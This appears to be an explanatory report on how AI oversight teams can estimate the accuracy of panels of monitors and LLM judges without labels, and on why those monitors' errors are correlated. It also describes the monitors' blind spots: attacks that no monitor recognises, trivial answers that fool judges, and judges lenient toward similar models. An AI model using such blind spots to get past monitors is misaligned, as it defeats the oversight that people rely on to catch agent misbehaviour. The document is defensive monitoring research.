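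They also trained detectors on labelled examples of false agreement. With mass-mean probes, a detector ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time when trained on the same data set, but only 64% when trained on the others. Guessing would give 50%. In 67 of 428 tests on a new data set, the detector did worse than guessing. Reading both models' activations gave no advantage over reading one model's, and a probe trained just to recognise true claims did better than the specialised detector. Within a data set, using a more accurate reader was the most effective way to find errors that two models shared.

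## What assumptions turn agreement into an accuracy estimate?

Unlabelled verdicts are consistent with almost any error rate, so estimating accuracy from them requires assumptions about the monitors. The usual assumption is conditional independence, which means that among transcripts with the same true verdict, knowing whether one monitor was wrong does not help predict whether another was. Such monitors can agree more often than chance only if their verdicts depend on the truth, so the amount of agreement indicates how accurate they are.

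### Three independent monitors

The mathematics is simplest if half of the transcripts are bad and each monitor is equally accurate on bad and good ones. Code a flag as +1 and a pass as −1, and let Y be the true verdict in the same code. For a monitor with accuracy a, define

v = 2a − 1

A monitor's verdict is scored 1 for "bad" and −1 for "good", and the transcript's true label, Y, is scored the same way. The monitor's v is twice its accuracy minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. If a monitor is 90% accurate on both bad and good transcripts, v is 0.8, and its average verdict is 0.8 on bad transcripts and −0.8 on good ones. In general, the average verdict is v × Y.

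The covariance of two monitors, written Q₁₂ for monitors 1 and 2, measures how far their verdicts vary together. Here it is just the average product of their verdicts, because each monitor flags half of the transcripts and its own verdicts average zero. Conditional independence allows us to multiply the two monitors' averages for each value of Y:

Q₁₂ = average of (v₁Y × v₂Y) = v₁v₂

The Y disappears because Y² is always 1. Two monitors give one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. Three monitors give three equations with three unknowns, and dividing removes v₂ and v₃:

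(Q₁₂ × Q₁₃) / Q₂₃ = v₁²

Suppose the three accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, so the v values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The covariances are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. An operator can calculate them without labels, since each is twice the pair's agreement rate minus 1, and the agreement rates are 74%, 66% and 62%. The formula gives v₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so v₁ is 0.8 and the first monitor's accuracy is 90%. Swapping the monitors' roles in the formula gives 80% and 70% for the others.

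But −0.8 squared is also 0.64, and a v of −0.8 corresponds to an accuracy of 10%. The three positive covariances show only that the v values have the same sign, so the monitors could all be better than chance or all worse. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) settles the sign by assuming that most of the classifiers are better than chance. That assumption is usually reasonable, but the verdicts cannot confirm it, and it could fail for a kind of misbehaviour that most monitors mistake for good work.

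The estimate also becomes unreliable when some monitors are weak, because the formula then divides by a small number. With 1,000 transcripts, sampling error alone could easily put Q₂₃ anywhere from 0.18 to 0.30. Even if the other two covariances were exactly right, the first monitor's estimated accuracy would then range from 96% down to 86%.

### The same formula with shared errors

Now suppose all three monitors are wrong together on a random 10% of the transcripts and behave as before on the rest. The monitors always agree on that 10%, so each covariance becomes 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1. The new values are 0.532, 0.388 and 0.316.

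| | Accuracy without shared errors | True accuracy with shared errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 | 90% | 81% | 90% |
| Monitor 2 | 80% | 72% | 83% |
| Monitor 3 | 70% | 63% | 74% |

The monitors have become less accurate, but two of the three estimates have gone up and the other has barely changed. The formula treats all agreement beyond chance as a sign of accuracy, so it counts the shared errors as evidence that the monitors are accurate.

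More transcripts would not help. If the monitors had all been right on that 10% instead of all wrong, every pattern of verdicts would have had the same frequency, and the true accuracies would have been 91%, 82% and 73%. The estimates are close to these figures because the formula cannot distinguish the two cases. Three independent monitors with the estimated accuracies would produce exactly the same frequencies, so no statistical test on these verdicts could detect the shared errors.

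### Estimating misses and false flags separately

Real transcripts are not evenly split between good and bad, and monitors miss misbehaviour and wrongly flag good work at different rates. With three monitors, there are therefore seven unknowns: three hit rates, three false-flag rates and the base rate of misbehaviour. Three monitors can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and because the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 1, they give seven independent numbers. Two monitors give only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

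In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard way of solving this problem. They wanted to estimate how often doctors made mistakes in assessing patients when nobody knew the correct assessments. Their method alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the error rates:

1. Guess the true verdicts, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate the base rate and each monitor's hit rate and false-flag rate.
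3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each transcript is bad, assuming conditional independence.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting each transcript as bad in proportion to its probability, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

In the worked example, where 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts are bad, three independent monitors would all flag about 513 transcripts. Exactly two would flag 500, exactly one 5,801, and none the other 93,186. The majority vote counts 1,013 transcripts as bad, which implies a hit rate of 84%. With the rates from this first round, a transcript with two flags has a 76% chance of being bad and one with a single flag has a 1.2% chance. Recalculating with these probabilities lowers the estimated hit rate to 82%, and further rounds bring it towards the true 80%. The method can therefore estimate how much misbehaviour the monitors miss, including some that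 none of them flag.

Agreement can show how accurate the monitors are only if their misses are independent. Suppose 200 of the transcripts that all three monitors passed, and we counted as good, are actually bad because they contain an attack that none of the monitors can recognise. The verdicts don't change, so the estimated hit rate is still 80% (800 out of 1,000), but the true rate is 67% (800 out of 1,200).

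The alternating method can also stop at a poor solution even when its assumption holds. Parisi and colleagues explain that each round makes the observed verdicts more probable under the model, but the result depends on the first guess, and a majority vote can be a bad start. They derive a better one from the covariances, using a more general version of the formula above:

Qᵢⱼ = 4θ(1 − θ) × (2πᵢ − 1) × (2πⱼ − 1)

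Here θ is the base rate, and π is a monitor's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad transcripts it flags and the share of good ones it passes. Each covariance is again a product of one number per monitor. Eigendecomposition, a standard calculation, recovers those numbers from a table of all the covariances, up to a common factor. This is why Parisi and colleagues call their approach spectral. The common factor does not affect the ranking of the monitors, but turning the ranking into accuracies requires the base rate. When 1% of transcripts are bad, 4θ(1 − θ) is only 0.04, so the covariances are small.

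Parisi and colleagues also consider a "cartel", a group of classifiers whose predictions track a target other than the truth. A cartel adds a second pattern to the covariances, but if the cartel is small enough, weighting votes by the spectral ranking limits its influence. Monitors could have the same effect without any coordination, for instance if several of them penalised long transcripts.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, estimate error rates with only two tests by applying both to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. Each population supplies three independent frequencies, for a total of six, which matches the number of unknowns: two hit rates, two false-positive rates and two base rates. An operator could likewise run two monitors on transcripts from two kinds of work with different rates of misbehaviour. This requires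 conditional independence, and each monitor must have the same hit and false-flag rates on both kinds of work. The second assumption is doubtful if the agent misbehaves more on one kind because its tasks are harder, since harder tasks may also be harder to monitor.

### An error about independence

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) starts from the exact relation d = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁₂, where d is the rate at which two monitors disagree, e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, and e₁₂ is the share of items on which both are wrong. If the monitors' errors are independent, e₁₂ equals e₁ × e₂. Three monitors then give three equations, one for each pair, for three unknown error rates.

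Corrada-Emmanuel notes that this replacement does not follow from conditional independence. It is generally correct only if monitors err equally often on bad and good items. In the worked example, each monitor misses 20% of bad transcripts but wrongly flags only 2% of good ones. Because both monitors err more often on bad transcripts, they are wrong together 80 times in 100,000, more than the 48 predicted by multiplying their overall error rates. The resulting estimate of each monitor's error rate is still close, at 2.15% instead of 2.18%, but it does not separate misses from false flags.

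Corrada-Emmanuel solves the equations for all eight patterns of verdicts exactly. The solution contains a square root, and a negative number under it proves that the classifiers' errors were not independent. The number was negative in one test on census records. In another test on the same kind of data, the errors were correlated but the solution looked plausible. It estimated that 211 of 1,000 items belonged to a class that actually had 400, and that one classifier's accuracy on that class was 80% when it was 55.5%.

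Corrada-Emmanuel also proposes a stricter check. Error rates in a finite test are ratios of whole numbers, so an irrational estimate proves some dependence too. However, this check would have flagged a test where the method worked fairly well, estimating 362 items instead of 400. Even classifiers that are independent in the long run almost never have exactly uncorrelated errors in a finite sample. Neither check measures whether the dependence is large enough to matter, which is what an operator needs to know.

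### How the assumption holds up for language models

Gorbett and colleagues used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate two models' error rates without labels, then took the lower rate as an upper limit on false agreement. This limit was unreliable. When the models answered directly, actual false agreement exceeded it for 132 of 379 combinations of data set and model pair. In each of these cases, the method must have underestimated at least one model's error rate.

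The failures depended heavily on the material, affecting 51 of 78 pairs on film reviews but only 9 of 105 on simple factual statements. With logistic probes, 51 pairs again failed on film reviews, but none failed on the factual statements or on questions about a passage. These counts are a minimum, because an estimate can stay within the limit and still be inaccurate. Better estimation cannot be expected to correct for strong correlation within a panel either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that, for a panel of nine models, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

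### Methods that allow some dependence

With four or more monitors, operators can look for dependence in the covariances. If all the monitors are conditionally independent, every covariance is a product vᵢvⱼ multiplied by the same constant, so for any four of them

Q₁₂ × Q₃₄ = Q₁₄ × Q₂₃

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) uses violations of this rule to sort classifiers into groups. Its model gives each group a hidden "teacher" that is sometimes wrong. The classifiers in a group imperfectly copy their teacher, including its mistakes, while different teachers err independently. The method first estimates how closely each classifier follows its teacher, then estimates the teachers' accuracy by treating them as independent monitors.

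Jaffe and colleagues tested this on programs that detect cancer mutations in DNA, built by laboratories around the world. They had three data sets with known answers, each with more than 100,000 items. On the first, which had 124 programs, a comparison of the groups with the true labels showed that the method had detected strong dependence correctly. The balanced error rates of the combined predictions were:

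| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| Method assuming independence | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Method allowing groups | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Best single program | 1.7% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Allowing for groups helped every time. The best single program still did better on the second data set, but a user would need labels to identify it.

The method assumes independence between groups of classifiers instead of between individual classifiers. If every monitor belongs to one group, the covariances follow the rule perfectly, as they would for independent monitors, but the calculation measures how well each monitor follows the group's hidden teacher instead of the truth. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that their model is not identifiable in general, partly because the teacher and the truth can play the same role in it. In their simulations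 with 20 classifiers, the method came close to the best possible result when up to six were dependent, but it became less accurate as the dependent group grew further because it no longer found the groups reliably.

*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) allows another kind of dependence. People write the digit four in different styles, and several classifiers may all struggle with one of them. The classifiers' errors are then correlated among fours as a whole but can be independent within each style. Similarly, monitors might all find data theft harder to detect than deleted tests. Steinhardt and Liang prove that three sources of evidence are still enough to estimate accuracy if they are independent within each subtype and distinguish the subtypes well enough.

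That second condition is hard for monitors to meet. With one monitor per source, verdicts of "pass" or "flag" can separate only two categories, and one of those is good work. To separate more, operators would need finer scores or several monitors combined into each source. They would also need more transcripts when one of the categories is rare.

Steinhardt and Liang's estimates of a digit classifier's error stayed accurate even when they darkened the test images to look very different from the training images. But they had assembled each image from the pixels of three images of the same digit, which guaranteed the independence that the method assumes. The experiment confirms that the method works when this assumption holds, but doesn't show how often real data satisfy it. Steinhardt and Liang list partly dependent sources as an open problem.

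*CARE*, by Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), was designed for panels of language models used as judges. It assumes that the judges' scores depend on the true quality of a response and on a few other hidden factors, such as its length. The method analyses which judges' scores vary together and separates direct links between particular judges from factors that affect many of them. By default, it treats the strongest of these shared factors as quality, assuming that quality causes most of the variation the judges share. If length affected the scores more than quality did, this rule would pick length. Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is in doubt.

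CARE was tested on 12 public data sets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On each of six sets of preferences and classifications, the version of CARE for discrete judgements was more accurate than Dawid–Skene. In two of these sets, the task was to choose the better or safer of two responses. Dawid–Skene chose correctly only 55% of the time there, compared with 70% for a simple majority vote, so assuming independence had made the combined verdict much worse. CARE chose correctly 78% and 73% of the time. On numerical scores, its largest reported reduction in error was 26.8% relative to a majority vote, but about 9% relative to a plain average on the same data.

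Another experiment used six kinds of wrong answer that exploit a known weakness in language-model judges. These answers were as short as a semicolon or the word "Solution", yet a majority of the judges accepted them 44% to 67% of the time. CARE eliminated the false acceptances for two of the six kinds, but still accepted 37% to 50% of the answers of the other four kinds. CARE can therefore remove some shared errors, but it is not a dependable defence against them. These tests measured the accuracy of combined verdicts, so they do not show how well CARE estimates the accuracy of each judge.

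### Disagreement between training runs

Jiang and Baek's observation that disagreement and error rates nearly match does not depend on the classifiers making independent errors. It comes from a longer paper, *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, by Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), which compared pairs of image classifiers trained separately on the same data. The error rate on new images was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the rate at which the two disagreed, both for classifiers that made few errors and for those that were wrong more than half of the time.

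Jiang and colleagues prove that disagreement equals error, on average over training runs, if the runs are well calibrated as a group. For verdicts of "pass" or "flag", calibration means that among items that a share h of all possible training runs would flag, a share h are bad. Two random runs disagree on such an item with probability 2h(1 − h). The probability that the item is bad and a random run passes it is h(1 − h), and the probability that it is good and the run flags it is the same, so the run is wrong with probability 2h(1 − h) too.

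For items that 80% of runs flag, calibration means that 80% are bad, and disagreement and error are then both 32%. If only 60% of those items are bad, the error rate rises to 44% while disagreement stays at 32%. Calibration also requires any item that every run flags to be bad, so the theorem assumes, rather than shows, that unanimous runs are right.

Kirsch and Gal (2022) raise this problem in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They show that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when people most want to use disagreement to estimate error. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels. Jiang and colleagues' original experiments gave mixed results when the data changed. The networks were trained on one style of picture (photos, paintings, cartoons or sketches) and tested on others. For networks first trained on a large general collection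 of images, disagreement was close to error for most combinations of styles, but not for photos to cartoons, photos to sketches or sketches to photos.

The same algebra applies to repeated answers from a language model, but these can be badly calibrated. If they were calibrated, an answer shared by at least 80% of runs would be wrong at most 20% of the time. In Ding's test of GPT-4.1, such answers were wrong 48% of the time. Disagreement between those runs would have greatly underestimated the model's error.

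Agreement-on-the-line, which Baek and colleagues described in 2022, uses labels from familiar data to estimate accuracy on new data. Earlier research had found that plotting many classifiers' accuracy on new data against their accuracy on familiar data often gives a straight line. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens for neural networks, the agreement rates of pairs of networks, plotted the same way, fall on nearly the same line. Users can therefore draw the line from agreement alone, which needs no labels, and use it to convert accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for new data.

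For example, suppose one pair of monitors agrees on 90% of familiar transcripts and 80% of new ones, while another pair agrees on 80% and 65%. On the line through these two points, agreement on new transcripts falls by 1.5 points for each point it falls on familiar ones. For a monitor with a measured accuracy of 85% on familiar transcripts, the same line gives an estimated accuracy of 72.5% on new ones. (Baek and colleagues rescale the percentages before fitting the line, but this example does not.) The method assumes that accuracy and agreement change in the same way. This pattern has been observed, but it does not hold for every change in the data or every type of classifier.

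*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extended this to language models fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular task. Copies of one pretrained model were often too similar for the method to work. Changing the order or selection of the training examples did not reliably solve this, but giving each copy a different random starting point for its final layer did. Models pretrained on different data could also produce the pattern. Operators who only prompt a ready-made model cannot vary its final layer, so they would have to rely on differences between models.

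## How independent are independently trained models?

To estimate accuracy from agreement, operators need monitors that make different mistakes. Using models from different developers does not guarantee this, because separately trained models can still get the same items wrong. Software engineers found the same problem in the 1980s with independently written programs.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

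In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Some advocates also wanted to test safety-critical software without an answer key by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was correct whenever both agreed. This works only if separately written programs rarely fail on the same input.

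Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

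Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases. This happened on 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and some were shared by programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson found nothing in the specification that would explain these mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would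 not have prevented many of the shared failures.

Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that critics had described it inaccurately. They had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and concluded that combining versions may improve reliability less than theory predicts, not that it is useless.

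### Why separate work leads to shared failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. The same reasoning applies to monitors. Let m be the share of all possible monitors that would be wrong on a particular item. Two monitors chosen at random are both wrong on it with probability m². Averaged over all items, this gives

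chance that both are wrong = (average of m)² + variance of m

The first term is the rate of shared errors we would expect if the models erred independently. The variance is zero only if every item is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes shared errors more common than that.

Suppose three quarters of bad transcripts are easy to catch and a quarter are hard, and monitors miss 5% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. Out of 1,000 bad transcripts, two monitors will both miss about 108, compared with 40 if all were equally hard. Their errors have a correlation of 0.42, although neither monitor has influenced the other.

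Adding monitors makes detection worse on the hard transcripts, where a single monitor misses 65% and a majority vote of three misses 72%. Eckhardt and Lee show that this happens with any input that more than half of the population of programs gets wrong. In one of their examples, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of five programs would fail less than once in a billion runs, but when some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate.

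"Hard" here means only that many monitors get the item wrong. They may do so because the evidence is obscure or because every developer's training encouraged the same mistake.

### Language models often choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 12.7% for random choices, and 60% of the time on the second, compared with 33%.

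More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. These effects are small compared with the average pair's agreement, which was about 30 points higher than random choice would produce.

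This measure does not apply directly to monitors that can only pass or flag, because two such monitors always give the same verdict when both are wrong. For them, it is more useful to measure how often both are wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. For verdicts with two options and no stated probabilities, it reduces to

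similarity = (share both right or both wrong − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

The expected share is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. The two independent monitors in the worked example have a Cohen's kappa of 0.22, but their similarity on this measure is only 0.015, which shows that their errors are almost unrelated. Kappa is higher because it includes agreement that comes from both monitors being right. The drawback of this measure is that calculating the accuracies requires an answer key.

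Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Similarity still correlated with score (0.35 to 0.65) after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor may therefore be too lenient towards an agent built on a similar model, accepting mistakes it would have made itself.

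Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. But shared mistakes can become rarer even as the correlation between the models' mistakes rises. If two monitors each miss 20% of bad transcripts and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, 8% of bad transcripts get past both. If they improve until each misses 5%, only 3.1% get past both, even if the correlation rises to 0.6.

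### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released in 2024 and 2025. In the main task, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

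To express the overlap in the judges' errors as a single number, Kohli used a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Suppose that k judges have errors with the same variance v, and that every pair of judges has an error correlation of r. The variance of their average error is then

v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For n independent judges it would be v / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

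n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation between Kohli's judges was 0.391, so the nine were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 independent judges

Five judges with a correlation of 0.391 would provide as much evidence as 1.95 independent judges, and no number of them could provide more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges would.

The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0% of the items, hardly better than its best member, which scored 71.8%. Kohli simulated judges that made the same kinds of errors at the same rates but voted independently, and their majority was correct on about 94%. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges. The nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%).

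Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings, because two thirds of the items were ones on which people disagreed moderately or strongly, and the majority label is not always the only defensible one. But the panel was worth only 2.67 judges even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was worth between 1.99 and 2.48 judges on two other sets of sentence pairs and a test of choosing the better of two responses. Its best member beat the panel's majority vote on all three.

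### When every model fails

The effective number depends only on the average correlation between pairs, which leaves out something operators need to know. Here are two ways in which three monitors could miss 1,000 bad transcripts:

| Number of monitors that miss a transcript | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 560 |
| One | 120 | 360 |
| Two | 240 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 80 |

Panels A and B each have three monitors. In both panels, each monitor misses 200 transcripts, and any two monitors have 80 of those misses in common. The error correlation is 0.25 for every pair, so by this measure each panel is equivalent to two independent monitors. But if people review every transcript that at least one monitor flags, panel A misses none and panel B misses 80. If they review only the transcripts that a majority flags, panel A misses 240 and panel B still misses 80.

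*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that for three or more models, error rates and pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. That rate limits the accuracy of any voting rule, because a vote cannot select a correct answer that no model gave.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to how often each pair failed together predicted about 2.3%. A simpler version, fitted to smaller groups, was accurate for two models but increasingly underestimated how often all the models failed together as the group grew.

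The result is based on only 17 problems, and the 95% interval for the true rate is 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key or the automatic grading could also make every model appear to fail. But Chen found the same pattern in a programming test, where 18 models all failed the same 5 of 63 problems.

The question format also mattered. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of 79 such questions. With options to choose from, some model in a large group will often guess correctly. A pass-or-flag verdict is also a choice between fixed options, but monitors may still all miss the same problem, since a monitor that notices nothing wrong will probably pass the transcript instead of guessing.

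### Judges of a different kind

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, asked whether judges with a different design would make different errors. They compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The decision models write no text and return only a probability for each permitted answer. The comparison used 5,003 judgements of essays, dialogues and other texts that people had also rated.

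Rao and Callison-Burch selected a decision model's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of ratings. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96.0% of the time and the same as the Decider 86.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, the expected rates would be 50.3% and 47.9%, allowing for each language model's general tendency to give a particular wrong answer. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors.

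A common way to save money is to let a cheap judge decide when it is confident and send the other items to a better one. This usually lowered the cost but improved accuracy little. When the better judge was one of the cheaper language models, the method never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points.

### What causes the shared errors?

Hard items are one possible cause of the models' correlated errors. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, and this disagreement explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one (13.5% with finer groups). On the other data sets it explained up to about a third. Kohli also simulated ten human judges for each item by drawing labels at random from those people had given. The ten simulated judges were worth 5.8 independent judges on the main task, which corresponds to an error correlation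 of about 0.08, far below the models' 0.391. So items that divide people are not the main cause. But some items may be easy for people and hard for language models, and Kohli's test could not separate these from other causes.

Hard items could also explain why better models have more similar errors. Knight and Leveson suggested that testing tends to remove each programmer's individual slips and leave the misconceptions that programmers share. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines whether debugging, which makes each version of a program more reliable, also makes the versions less diverse. Training may similarly make monitors more reliable but less diverse.

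Some of the correlation may come from the answer key. When people disagree about an item, several judges may choose the same defensible answer and all be marked wrong. On the sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items that had divided the raters. Chance can also make errors correlate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. But if two forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, both have an error of 0.7, even if 70% was the best possible forecast. These correlations therefore overstate how much the models share a bias.

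Shared instructions can cause shared errors. In one case, a badly framed question led three capable judges to blame an agent for reporting a teammate's mistake. It is less clear how much shared instructions contribute when the question is sound. Kohli reworded the prompt and reversed the order of the answer options, and the panel's effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. These results suggest that the original wording was not the cause, but all nine judges received the same new prompt each time, so the experiment did not test whether giving each judge different instructions would make a difference.

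Overlapping training data is a plausible cause of shared errors because all the large developers train on much of the public internet. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests overlapping data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes, but does not test them separately. Developers rarely disclose their data, so outsiders cannot measure the overlap. The most direct evidence is Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that averaging reward models helped more when the models already differed before the final stage of training. This suggests that early training causes some of the shared errors, but does not show which part of early training is responsible.

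Models can also inherit errors through distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output. The Decider's training code used an OpenAI model to label some examples, and one of the language models that repeated the Decider's errors was closely related to that model. But Perplexity has not said how many examples it labelled this way, and Jev's training data are unknown. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research on preference leakage, a related problem that arises when a judge is also a source of another model's training data.

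Common ancestry has clearer effects. Two Llama models, one of which was built by adding vision to a related text model, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of such questions, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An operator who chose that pair because the models came from different developers would have gained almost nothing.

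Finally, monitors may see each other's verdicts, which could make their errors much more correlated. The students who wrote the 27 programs were told not to confer, and Kohli's judges answered separately, so errors can be strongly correlated without contact. These experiments don't measure how much correlation contact would add. If one of the two independent monitors in the worked example copied the other's verdict half the time, their misses would have a correlation of 0.5, which would triple the number of bad transcripts that both miss.

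### Does a different model family help?

Several studies have compared the error correlation of models from the same family with that of models from different families. One of them, *SynthAVE* (2026), used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping products. The last column below uses Kish's formula to show what each difference would mean for a panel of nine monitors:

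| | Same family | Different families | Nine monitors would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.0, rising to 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.7, rising to 2.4 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.7, rising to 1.9 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.1, rising to 2.2 |

Using monitors from different model families lowered the correlation every time, but never enough to make nine monitors as informative as three independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues also found a lower correlation across families, but how often two models accepted the same false claim hardly changed.

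Kohli's figure for models of the same family is uncertain because it comes from only two pairs. The three most strongly correlated pairs in that study were all from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the panel's worth from 2.18 to 1.93, partly because there were two fewer judges and partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

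Different models give more independent answers than repeated runs of one model. In one of Chen's tests, errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from the best model and 0.42 across six different models of similar accuracy. By Kish's formula, nine runs of that model would be equivalent to 1.2 independent judges, and nine different models to 2.1. Combining three answers from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three from the best model.

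The models' similar accuracy was important for this result. When Chen took every group of three from 15 models of unequal quality, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. *SynthAVE*'s panel, by contrast, beat all of its individual judges even though its effective number of judges was only about 2.6, so a panel with a low effective number can still be useful.

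None of these comparisons shows why using a different family helps. Models from different developers differ in data, architecture, size and later training, and they may still have been trained on the same data or distilled from the same model without anyone disclosing it. To separate the causes, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one of these respects and compare their errors on the work that monitors do. Kohli warns that the correlation between judges' errors may differ in tasks such as code review, and none of these studies had models look for misbehaviour in an agent's transcripts.

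## How much should agreement raise confidence in a verdict?

Monitors that share some errors can still provide evidence when they agree. The strength of this evidence depends on how often they would give the same verdicts on a bad transcript and on a good one. Statisticians compare the two with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (chance of these verdicts on a bad transcript) / (chance of these verdicts on a good one)

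Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, an operator multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

In the worked example, 1,000 of the 100,000 transcripts are bad, so the odds of misbehaviour start at 1 to 99. Each monitor passes 20% of the bad transcripts and 98% of the good ones. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.98, or about 0.204, which cuts the odds of misbehaviour to about a fifth. A flag is much stronger evidence, because its ratio of 0.80 / 0.02 multiplies the odds by 40.

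If the monitors' errors are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Three passes then have a combined ratio of 0.204³, or 0.0085, which makes the odds that a transcript is bad about 118 times lower. All three monitors would pass 93,186 transcripts, and 8 of these would be bad.

### A blind spot common to every monitor

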